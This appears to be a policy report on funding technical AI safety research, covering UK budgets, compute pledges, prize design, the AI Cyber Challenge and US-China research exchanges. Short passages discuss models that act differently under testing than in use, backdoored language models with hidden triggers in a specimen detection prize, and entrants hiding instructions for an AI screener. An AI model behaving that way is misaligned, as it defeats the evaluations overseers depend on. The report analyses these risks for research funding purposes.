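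Most of these programmes are too recent to judge by their results. Few of the Alignment Project's teams can have finished by October 2026, since the institute announced their awards in February and many projects last a year or more. Each team must submit a final report on its findings and their impact. NSF's first projects began in 2023 and are old enough to evaluate.

### How much of Britain's £600 million is for safety research?

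On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a package of AI spending that news organisations put at around £600 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the items in the package, and those with a stated sum add up to £621 million. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Budget confirmed the package.

| Purpose | £ million |
|---|---|
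| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Biosecurity | 165 |
| Cyber defence | 130 |
| Investment in British AI companies | 60 |
| Research and procurement for health, AI security and safe adoption | 60 |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 |
| Research on AI's economic effects | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
| Prize for AI that solves everyday problems | 15 |

Only the £120 million for the AI Security Institute, 19% of the total, is clearly for technical safety. That money pays for research, testing new models and writing technical standards, and the Treasury does not mention grants to outside researchers. Part of the £60 million procurement scheme, which also covers health and social care, may go to safety. Counting all of it would raise the share to 29%.

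Most of the biosecurity and cyber money is for using AI as a defence. A laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines, and a new centre will use it to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems. These projects could limit the damage if someone misused AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, but they are mostly not research on making AI systems reliable or controllable.

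The biosecurity laboratory also has up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the government's own £100 million. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the companies will provide computing and model credits, access to their most capable models and, in Anthropic's case, technical support. The combined total of up to £300 million is therefore not all cash, and it is for biosecurity rather than AI safety.

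### Nvidia's pledge

Ten days before the government set out its package, the chip company Nvidia promised $250 million of computing to safety research in Britain. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that Nvidia will provide $50 million a year for five years, through British cloud providers. The main beneficiaries include an Oxford-led laboratory called BOLD, a project led by University College London called SOFAIR, and Imperial College London. Much of their work will be on the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and on robots.

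Each year's computing is worth roughly £38 million, more than the whole Alignment Project. It could give academics the computing they need to experiment on large models, which a salary grant does not provide. But computing time does not cover salaries, so a laboratory with a large allocation and no budget for staff may run bigger versions of experiments it already had in mind, or leave part of the allocation unused.

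The dollar value is also hard to interpret. Nvidia might value an hour of computing at the price a customer would pay, at what it costs to provide, or at something in between. Using the customer price could make the gift look much larger than its cost to Nvidia. Recipients care more about how many hours they get, on which chips, and whether they can use those hours for any safety experiment. If computing becomes cheaper over the five years, $50 million will buy more in the last year than in the first.

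### From a pledge to a payment

Newspapers usually report funding when it is announced, several steps before it reaches researchers. The £27 million announced for the Alignment Project in February 2026 includes the £15 million announced in July 2025, so adding the two figures would count £15 million twice. OpenAI's gift is listed as £5.6 million in British announcements and $7.5 million in the company's own.

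The amount awarded can also differ from the amount paid so far. Suppose a team won £480,000 for a two-year project that began in March 2026, with equal monthly payments of £20,000. Because the programme pays in arrears, the team would have received six payments, or £120,000, by the end of September. The other £360,000 would depend on the team's progress. If the team could not complete the project, the funder might stop paying or ask for part of the money back.

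The length of a funding commitment matters most in comparisons between countries. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, reports that the AI Security Institute received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has a budget of about £66 million a year, while the equivalent American agency has $10 million a year. The British institute's annual budget is therefore about nine times the American agency's, but comparing the £240 million with the American figure would make it look more than 30 times as well funded.

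The "additional" £120 million announced for the institute in October equals nearly two years of its current budget. The institute can expand a great deal if all of this money comes on top of that budget, but it will grow by less if part of it replaces funding that is due to end. The Treasury did not say over how many years it would pay the money.

An announcement is therefore most useful when the funder states how much of the total is new cash, which years it covers, and who will receive it. The funder should later publish how much it paid. For credits, it should publish both the maximum available and the amount recipients used, which could be far below a limit such as "up to £100 million".

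### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding and nearly half of the money added in February. The case for accepting it is that a shared fund gets companies to help pay for research they all benefit from, and that the results are more likely to be public than if each company did the work itself.

Corporate funding risks giving companies influence over research that may reflect badly on them. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's assurance that its money does not influence how the programme selects projects. Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant and the institute selects the projects, which puts some distance between the company and the researchers.

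The programme's rules are looser than that assurance, because they let each funder score full applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to its grants. Limits on publication depend on the project and its funder, and under the rules researchers who expect to publish should check with their sponsor first. The rules date from before OpenAI joined, and there is no public evidence that any company has used them to block a project or a paper. They may exist mainly for venture capital investors, who often want to keep commercial information private. But they still allow funders a degree of influence that a government could easily rule out.

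A company could influence which research gets funded without vetoing any proposals. If the panel approved 80 proposals, the fund could afford 60, and one company picked which proposals its own money supported, that company could pass over studies of weaknesses in its products and choose good research on other subjects. The government could use its own share to fund the proposals the company avoided, but only while it had enough money left. If all contributors instead paid into a common pool and the panel ranked the proposals, the company's preferences would not affect which ones were funded.

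Government money does not make a fund fully independent either. The AI Security Institute tests models made by companies that contribute to the Alignment Project, and it values early access to those models. A company that disliked the institute's work could reduce its cooperation whether or not it had given the project money. Computing credits also make researchers dependent on a company, since they may have to follow its terms of use while looking for faults in its models. Researchers who receive cash can buy computing elsewhere and study a competitor's system or an open one.

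### Public money beside industry spending

CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* compares the British package with the costs of a single company, Anthropic, which had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in 2025. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $35 million) would have covered those expenses for roughly one day.

Anthropic's distance from the one-third target can't be calculated from its operating expenses, because they include much besides research. If, for example, half of the $12 billion went to AI research, a third of that would be $2 billion a year for safety, or about 57 times the Alignment Project's total funding. Anthropic already spends some money on safety, and it may be closer to the target than a comparison with public grants suggests, depending on how it classifies work that improves both safety and performance.

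Governments also spend heavily on the growth of the AI industry. *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, a 2025 release from Britain's technology department (DSIT), lists almost £500 million for a unit that invests in domestic AI companies and up to £250 million for computing. If Britain's AI budget consisted only of those two items and the institute's £240 million, safety would receive 24% of it. A one-third share would require £375 million for safety, with the other two items unchanged. The true share is probably lower than 24%, since Britain spends public money on AI in many other ways and the institute does more than research.

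No public grant programme on the present scale could match what companies spend. But the Alignment Project might fund about 180 researcher-years, which would be a substantial addition to a field of perhaps a few hundred people, provided that most of the researchers it funds would otherwise have worked outside the field.

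## When does a prize work, and what could an AI safety prize reward?

Governments have paid for AI safety research almost entirely through grants and contracts. An inducement prize would move the risk of failure from the government to the researchers, and most entrants would spend money and win nothing.

### What a team can expect to win

A team has reason to enter if

chance of winning × prize + value of the reputation gained > cost

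Suppose a government offers $10 million for a new method, 20 equally good teams compete, and there is a 50% chance that any of them will succeed. Each team has a 2.5% chance of winning, worth $250,000 on average. That is enough to justify a $200,000 project for the money alone, but a $1 million project is worth trying only if the team expects $750,000 worth of other benefits or someone pays part of the cost in advance.

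Limiting the number of entrants would help only a little. If the teams succeed or fail independently, a 50% chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds means that each has about a 3.4% chance of solving the problem. Even a team with no rivals would then win only about $340,000 on average. Million-dollar projects are a bad bet more because the problem is difficult than because the teams compete. For 20 teams to break even on average, the government would have to offer about $40 million.

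Averages also don't show how risky it is to compete. A large company can tolerate a 97.5% chance of getting nothing, but a university laboratory can't rely on a 2.5% chance of winning to pay salaries.

Some teams compete for prizes even when the average entrant loses money. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that 26 teams together spent over $100 million trying to win a $10 million prize for suborbital spaceflight, which the X-Prize Foundation awarded in 2004. On average, each team spent nearly $4 million for a return of less than $400,000. The teams may have wanted fame or future customers, or they may have overestimated their chances. The funder gets a bargain when this happens, but relying on it is risky in safety research, where a solution may have few customers.

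### Prizes and grants

Prizes work better than grants when the goal is clear, the government does not know who can reach it, and success is easy to check. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison, a self-taught clockmaker whom a committee of astronomers would probably not have picked for a grant, solved the problem in the 1750s. A ship's position is about as concrete a test as a funder could hope for, yet Harrison waited until 1773 for partial payment, after a bitter dispute over the conditions.

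Grants work better than prizes when researchers need money at the start or when the most useful result might be something nobody thought to ask for. Grants also fund informative failures. A team that shows a popular approach to alignment cannot work saves others years of effort, but it would win nothing from a prize for making the approach work. Competitors for a prize also have a reason to keep their findings secret until the deadline, and several may unknowingly pursue the same idea. These problems affect much of the exploratory research that companies neglect, so prizes could replace only some of the grants for it.

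A funder can also combine the two, by paying promising entrants something in advance and keeping a large reward for the end. One such hybrid is China's *jiebang guashuai* schemes, in which officials publish a list of problems and fund whichever team takes one on.

### Promising to buy a product

A prize usually goes to the first or best solution. Under an advance market commitment, the funder pays for each unit that buyers take, and several suppliers can benefit. In the best-known case, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers that signed up agreed to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the donors added another $3.50 to the early doses to help pay for new factories. The $1.5 billion could fund that supplement for about 430 million doses. GlaxoSmithKline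 and Pfizer signed the first supply agreements in 2010, and dozens of poor countries later introduced the vaccine.

Both companies had already developed their vaccines for rich countries, so the commitment did more to secure factory capacity and a low price than to bring about a discovery. No group of similar countries was left out of the scheme, so it is hard to say how many children would have received the vaccine without it.

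A purchase commitment for AI safety would need a product that someone wants to use. Suppose a government wanted software that detects when an AI agent exceeds its permissions. It could set a standard and promise to add $40,000 a year to the $10,000 that a hospital or public agency pays for a program that meets it. Limiting the offer to the first 100 buyers would cap the cost at $4 million a year. Because buyers would also be spending their own money, a program that met the standard but frustrated its users would earn little. This could work for tools that are nearly ready, but it would do little for more basic research, such as a proof about scalable oversight, which has no buyers.

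### Medals for farm machinery

Famous cases such as Harrison's clock cannot show whether prizes generally produce more innovation, because nobody knows what would have happened without the prizes. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas looked for better evidence by matching the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England with British patents. Every year the society announced which kinds of machines it would reward at its next show. Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 inventions, and the society made 1,986 awards.

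More generous prizes attracted slightly more entrants. Doubling the prize money for a category raised the number of entrants by about 7%, while adding one medal raised it by 12%. The number of cash prizes the society offered mattered more than their size.

From 1856 to 1872, the society chose prize areas by a fixed three-year rotation. It tested implements for tillage and drainage one year, machines for growing and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops and animal feed in the third. The timing of a prize in those years therefore did not depend on which technology was advancing fastest. If the society had instead chosen areas where inventors were already making progress, its prizes would have looked more effective than they were.

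During the rotation, each additional medal was associated with 8% more patents in its category, and 18% more patents that the owner later paid £50 to renew, a sign that they were valuable. Doubling the prize money raised patenting by less than 1%. Over the whole century, neither money nor medals had a statistically clear effect on patents. The evidence that these prizes produced more inventions therefore comes from the 17-year rotation, and some of the estimates for medals weaken when the analysis also accounts for prize money.

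Medals probably worked as advertising. Cash prizes averaged only about a third of the sale price of one machine, but the winner could tell farmers that the society's engineers had tested the machine. An AI safety medal could similarly help a company sell monitoring software or a young academic find a job.

Brunt and colleagues also asked whether inventors had merely switched categories to follow the prizes. They concluded in their 2011 working paper that switching could not explain the increase in patents, but wrote in the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), that switching explained part of the increase. They also acknowledged that inventors might have held back a machine until prizes were next offered in its category.

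An agricultural society does not clearly gain when a prize for harvesters draws an inventor away from work on drainage. But a government that wants to increase safety's share of AI research would welcome a prize that drew researchers away from making models more powerful, and would be disappointed only if they left other safety work.

Other historical prizes did less well. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand inducement prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors with something valuable to sell usually took out patents instead. *Inventing Prizes* concludes more broadly that administered reward systems had faults in design and practice that may be inherent in rewards set outside the market. A researcher with a commercially valuable AI safety method might well ignore a government prize and go to a company, but this is less discouraging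 than it sounds because companies already pay for that kind of work.

### Do recognition prizes make fields grow?

A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, goes to work already done, so it cannot have funded that work, but it might draw other people to the subject. After the Great Exhibition of 1851, where judges gave awards to outstanding exhibits, American patenting rose by 40% in the winning technologies compared with the other exhibits. A comparison with inventions that *Scientific American* described on its front page suggests that publicity was an important reason for the increase.

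*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) studied 405 scientific prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. It linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers. It then matched each of these topics with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the previous ten years on six measures, including papers, citations and new entrants.

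Ten years after the prize, the winners' topics produced 40% more papers a year than the matched topics and attracted 37% more new entrants and 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists. Nearly half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time. Topics grew most after prizes for recent work, and prize money made a smaller difference.

Jin and colleagues describe the relationship between prizes and topic growth as non-causal, so their result does not show that a government could enlarge alignment research by more than a third with an inexpensive prize. A prize committee reads papers and talks to experts, so it may recognise a breakthrough before it shows up in publication counts. In that case, the topic would have grown without the prize. Matching on past growth cannot rule this out.

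The effect also varied across topics. About 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matches, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For a subset of topics with NIH funding records, funding stayed flat after the prize, so extra NIH grants do not explain the growth in those topics. Recognition prizes are cheap enough to be worth trying in AI safety, but a funder should not count on a 37% increase in new researchers.

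### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the Pentagon's DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, is probably the closest a government has come to a large AI safety prize. Teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. This was a use of AI for defence, not research on making AI itself safe, but the organisers had to solve many of the problems that a safety prize would raise.

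DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. The top three teams in the August 2025 final received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, less than a third of the total. DARPA had paid the rest earlier, giving seven small businesses $1 million each to prepare and the seven finalists $2 million each. Each finalist also had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits for the final. The finalists' funding therefore did not depend entirely on a small chance of winning at the end.

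*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the competition went from 42 teams to seven and how the organisers scored them. A team earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw existed by making a program crash or misbehave, and up to six for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking anything else. Late submissions lost up to half their points. A team could also gain seven points for correctly grouping its findings about one flaw, or lose seven for grouping them wrongly, because a misleading report wastes a programmer's time.

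Wrong submissions also reduced a team's score on each piece of software. If half of its submissions were correct, it lost about 6%, and if 40% were correct, it lost 13%. These figures fit a simple formula, in which a is the share of correct submissions:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − a)⁴

The penalty is mild for a team that is right half the time, so teams could experiment without losing much. It becomes severe for a team that mostly guesses, which would lose about two thirds of its score at 10% accuracy.

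#### Results

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams in the challenge's final together found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in the software, and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. The average cost per task in the final was about $152.

DARPA first announced that it had planted 70 flaws, and later corrected the number. CyberScoop's reported success rates of 77% and 61% are based on the original count. If the organiser of a well-funded contest can miscount flaws it planted itself, the organisers of a prize with a vaguer goal should expect disputes.

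The improvement between the two rounds also does not measure what the prize achieved. The language models that every team used improved during that year, and the rules changed. In the semifinal, a team had to prove that a flaw existed before it could score for a patch, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repair than at discovery. For the final, the organisers tested patches against the proofs from all the teams. There was no comparison group of similar researchers working without a prize, so it is unclear how much of this progress would have happened anyway.

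The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They had done about equally well on planted flaws in C and Java, but according to CyberScoop, their systems automatically patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java and none of the six in C. Eighteen cases are too few to be sure, but the contrast suggests that testing safety tools on artificial flaws may not show how well they handle real ones.

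#### What became of the tools

DARPA made teams agree to publish their systems before they could accept prize money, and it added $1.4 million for using the technology in important software. All seven finalists released their code.

More than half a year later, most people still could not use the software. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined the seven systems and found that each depended on the cloud set-up its team had built for the contest, which the organisers had since shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Teams had also built each system as a single block, so it was hard to combine one team's method for finding flaws with another's for fixing them. When Chin and colleagues adapted the winning system to run on ordinary machines, it found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects. Several of the researchers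 work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they had an advantage most potential users lack.

Much of this is due to the scoring, which gave teams points for finding and fixing flaws quickly but none for making a system that others could install. To get usable tools, the organizers of a safety prize would have to hold back part of the money until someone outside the team had used its tool.

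### Private prizes for AI safety

No government or international body seems to have announced a large prize for technical AI safety research in 2025 or 2026, though a small one could easily have been missed. The £15 million prize in Britain's October 2026 package is not for safety research. Private organisations have offered only small safety prizes.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, invited proposals for eliciting latent knowledge. For example, an AI system might be guarding a diamond when a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the security camera. The system may have information that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong. The problem is how to train the system to report the theft when its trainers can reward only the answers that look right to them.

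The centre received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. With nothing to run or measure, the judges read each proposal and tried to think of a case in which a system trained that way would still report what people expected to hear. No proposal solved the problem, so the money went to promising ideas.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also launched in 2022, offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, because such tasks might reveal faults that get worse as models grow. The organisers gave 11 third prizes, worth $5,000 each under the rules, but withheld the $100,000 grand prize and all the second prizes because no entry met their standard for them. When researchers later tested the 11 winning tasks on a much larger model, performance kept getting worse with size on only four, which suggests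 the organisers were right to withhold the top prizes.

The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, paid $250,000 in 2025 to the winners of SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks. It awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The judges had to decide whether a benchmark was useful, which is easier than deciding whether an AI system is safe. But one of the top winners measures how well AI systems can hack, so a high score on it does not show that a system is safe.

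The newest of these prizes reward existing work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, announced $48,000 of awards in September, after $27,000 in July, for about two dozen researchers in all. Harms chose the winners alone and deliberately passed over several of the field's best-known thinkers in favour of less established researchers. Harms hopes that if the awards become regular, predictable and large, researchers will start to aim for them. A recognition prize would then also work as an inducement.

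These four efforts have paid out roughly $650,000, about 2% of the AI Cyber Challenge's prize money. They show that people will enter safety contests for small sums, but nobody has published a comparison of what entrants and similar non-entrants did afterward.

### What could a judge check?

A judge can test a security patch by running the input that used to crash the program. Nobody can yet write the equivalent for AI safety, a test that only a safe system passes. Tests can prove that a system is unsafe by producing one serious failure, but they can't prove that it is safe, however many it passes. If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, a judge can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. A widely used system might face a billion similar situations, so it could still fail nearly a million times.

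Even that weak guarantee holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between testing and use. A large prize for passing a safety test would give developers another reason to train systems specifically to pass it.

A prize could avoid this problem by rewarding a narrower achievement. The organisers could plant a fault in an AI model, as DARPA did in ordinary software, and pay for a tool that finds it. Because they would already know the right answer, the results would be easy to judge and hard to dispute. But planted faults may differ from natural ones, as the unpatched C flaws suggest.

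Hidden tests make it harder for entrants to prepare for the particular questions. The Royal Agricultural Society kept the public away from its trials until the judges had finished, to prevent cheating. The Inverse Scaling Prize used some models that entrants could not try themselves. A test stays hidden only if the organisers limit the number of attempts, because a team that can submit 500 times and see its score each time will learn a good deal about the answers.

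Expert juries can judge work for which no test exists, such as a new theory of how to supervise a superhuman system. But juries are expensive, their members often know the entrants when the field is small, and they may prefer a well-written proposal to a correct one. Several judges who score separately and publish their reasons would be harder to sway than one judge, but they will still share any mistaken assumption that the whole field holds.

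A funder can also pay people to find failures in AI safeguards. Unsafe behaviour is easier to prove than safe behaviour, since anyone who claims that a safeguard fails can demonstrate the failure, and the judges need only repeat it. But someone still has to fix the safeguard. Chin and colleagues mention that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, criticised Google for reporting valid flaws without supplying patches. A bounty for breaking AI safeguards would similarly need to come with money for fixing them.

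Staged awards help teams with the cost of entering and let organisers correct their mistakes. The AI Cyber Challenge's organisers learned from the semifinal that their rule on patches was unfair, then ran three unscored practice rounds before the final. But the funder must pick teams early, on limited evidence, much as it would for a grant.

### Entries produced by AI agents

AI agents can make it worthwhile to submit many entries that are unlikely to win. Suppose an agent can produce a plausible entry for $20, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning $10 million. Each entry is worth $100 on average, so it makes sense to submit many. If an expert needs two hours at $100 an hour to find the mistake in each, judging 10,000 of them would cost $2 million.

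Something like this has already happened with bug bounties, which software projects pay for reports of security flaws. Chin and colleagues note that the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, closed their bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed the reviewers. The reports took little effort to write, but reviewers had to check each claim by hand.

Judging prize entries was expensive long before AI. By 1878 the Royal Agricultural Society was spending about £2,000 a year on its trials, when a typical prize was around £50, and cost was a major reason it later held fewer competitions. It charged non-members five shillings to enter and returned the money if the machine was genuinely new, whether or not it worked. A similar refundable deposit would deter people from mass-producing entries with AI, without costing serious teams much.

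Organisers can also refuse any entry that lacks evidence a computer can check, which shifts the work of checking to the entrant. They could use AI to screen the rest, but some entrants would tailor their entries to the screener or hide instructions to it in their text.

Banning AI-written entries would be hard to enforce and probably unwise. Zhang and colleagues report that AI wrote over 90% of the code in the system that came fourth in the AI Cyber Challenge. If agents can do useful safety research cheaply, a funder should want entrants to use them, as long as the burden of failed attempts falls on someone other than the judges.

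### A specimen prize

The following rules would govern an imagined £10 million prize for a program that detects backdoors in language models. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular date or phrase, and then acts against its user's instructions.

1. The program receives a model but no list of possible triggers. To win, it must identify at least 90% of the models with backdoors and wrongly flag no more than 5% of the others.
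2. The final test uses 400 models, half of them with backdoors. Three independent groups prepare the models, and their members cannot enter. One group's methods do not appear in any practice material.
3. A jury gives 20 teams £100,000 each to start. After a year, the six that do best on a hidden test receive £500,000 each. The remaining £5 million is for the final, which is also open to teams that received nothing earlier.
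4. Each team pays a £500 deposit and may submit one program per round. It gets the deposit back if its program runs and does better than guessing.
5. Teams may use AI agents. A named person must answer the judges' questions about how the program works.
6. Any program that passes the final must pass again on a fresh set of 400 models.
7. Winners publish their code. They receive the last fifth of their money only after two outside laboratories have run the program on their own machines.
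8. If no program passes, nobody receives the final £5 million, and the organisers repeat the test a year later.

The last rule has a precedent. In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society offered a gold medal for a machine to bind sheaves of grain, but withheld it because no entry worked well enough. It awarded the medal the next year to an improved machine.

The sixth rule makes it less likely that a program wins by luck. A program with a true detection rate of 85% has nearly a 3% chance of detecting at least 90% of the backdoors in a test with 200 of them. If 20 such programs enter and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If a program must also pass a second test, that chance falls to between 1% and 2%.

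Entrants could still try to game the prize. Creating a backdoor usually requires extra training, and a program might detect traces of that training without finding the backdoor. The organisers could give the normal models the same amount of harmless extra training, but they might overlook another difference. A team could enter several times under different names, or befriend someone in a group that prepares the models. A submitted program could also try to send the test models back to its makers, so the organisers would have to run it offline.

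A team could also win honestly with a program of little use. Suppose one in every 1,000 models that companies release has a backdoor. A program that only just meets the standard would catch nine in ten of these, but it would raise about 55 false alarms for each one it caught. The organisers could demand a much lower rate of false alarms, but measuring it would require thousands of test models, which also cost money to train.

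The hardest problem is that a program that detects planted backdoors may not detect harmful behaviour that arises by accident in training. The outside laboratories could test the winning program on models in which researchers have already confirmed such accidental behaviour by other means. But few such models exist, and their faults are often public, so entrants could prepare for them.

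## What do research exchanges add that money does not?

Research exchanges can supply some of the know-how and trust that money alone cannot. A team funded to build a test for hidden faults in AI models may still not know what another laboratory learned from its failed attempts, and a rival government may not believe the team's result. Exchanges also need funding, since someone has to pay for the researchers' time.

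Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Coordination is easier to agree on, but countries share less knowledge.

### What each kind of exchange provides

Visiting posts and fellowships let researchers learn things that nobody has written down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found none who had succeeded from published sources alone (*The TEA Set*, 1974). AI researchers often publish their code, so they may depend less on personal contact. But a paper on red-teaming may leave out the attacks that failed, and a visitor can learn about those from the people who tried them.

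People also take what they know to new employers. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, gives the example of Jade Leung, who left an AI governance centre at Oxford and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. The essay credits her with bringing risk frameworks and professional contacts to the institute. Her move alone doesn't show how much the institute learned from her.

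Joint testing by two state institutes lets each see how the other got its results. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. That year, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also ran a pilot exercise using Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot testing software. China was not among the network's founding members, so these tests are evidence of what friendly governments can do together. In December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

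Countries can also share test methods and data without running joint tests. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same hacking task, and the model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. One that allows five, and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, will report 67% if the attempts are independent. Each could accuse the other of hiding or exaggerating a danger when they have only defined success differently. Common software and agreed definitions prevent this, and they are easy to copy once they exist.

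Government dialogues can provide early warning of accidents. Scientists may hear about an accident informally, but only a government can promise to notify another government and name an official who will take its calls. There is little evidence yet that such warnings get through when they concern AI, because the channel that the United States and China agreed to set up dates only from September 2026.

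### Expert dialogues

Experts can keep talking when their governments will not. In a Track 2 dialogue, specialists from different countries meet without speaking for their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began one on AI in October 2019. They have since held 12 rounds, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. China Focus attributes the dialogue's continuity partly to its funding from private foundations.

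The dialogue's participants published a glossary in 2024 that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. This shows that the two sides have exchanged definitions, but it is less clear whether anyone outside the dialogue uses them. The American agency that writes technical standards has no procedure for adopting them.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, best known for the demand that a third of AI research budgets go to safety, are more technical. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, has convened five of them since October 2023, at Ditchley Park near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself autonomously. In Shanghai they discussed deception by AI systems.

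Later work has taken up some of the forum's ideas. The Venice meeting proposed research on verifying claims about AI systems, and Bucknall and colleagues later judged this a promising topic for rivals to work on together. But two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, and another, Yoshua Bengio, takes part in the dialogues, so their paper is not independent evidence of the forum's influence.

The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities, has 88 signatories, some of them from China. It shows that researchers from rival countries can agree on what needs studying. Nobody seems to have tested whether it changed what the signatories study, which would require comparing their later papers with those of similar researchers who did not sign.

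China Focus claims that research cooperation between the two countries intensified after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Its evidence is mostly meetings and joint statements rather than experiments. Joint papers are a better measure of shared work. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, though most American papers had no foreign co-author. Their figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they cannot show whether the newer dialogues led to more joint research.

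### The nuclear record

The United States has helped rivals secure dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s, American officials shared the basic designs of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

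In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this case with American dealings with Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that the complexity of the technology affects how much governments share. Officials can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but more sophisticated safeguards depend on unwritten knowledge, and sharing them may reveal how a weapon works. Governments are unlikely to share much about these safeguards unless scientists on both sides already know and trust one another.

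The later cases fit this explanation fairly well. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the heads of American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other, and their staff then worked together to secure nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories had a much shorter exchange in the 1990s, and the United States did not share permissive action links with China. After 2001, Pakistan received equipment and training to guard its arsenal, but not American permissive action links.

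Politics could also explain much of this pattern. A government that already wants to cooperate lets its scientists meet, so contact may be a sign of goodwill rather than a cause of it. Russia in the 1990s was also poor and no longer an enemy. Four relationships are too few to separate these explanations.

Contact between American and Chinese nuclear experts outlasted official cooperation but did not save it. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and dealt with threats such as nuclear terrorism. The programme grew out of long-standing relationships between scientists in the two countries. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear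 security, but that experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026 (NTI, 2026).

Some of the nuclear experience carries over to AI. A rule that a human must approve an AI agent's spending is as easy to explain as an early permissive action link. Running a reliable test for deception takes far more practical knowledge, so contact between researchers could matter there. The nearest precedent for a joint AI test is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped the two governments make progress on arms control because they could see that the measurements worked.

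AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that some safety methods make an AI system more useful, whereas a lock on a bomb does not make the bomb more powerful. Governments owned the nuclear laboratories, but private companies own most advanced AI models and have trade secrets to protect. AI researchers in the two countries already meet and publish together far more freely than weapons designers ever did, so if governments still share little, lack of contact is probably not the main obstacle.

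### Which topics could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about each of four possible areas of joint work. Would working on it together advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide? Would it help a rival catch up? Would it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a power grid? Would it give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

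| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

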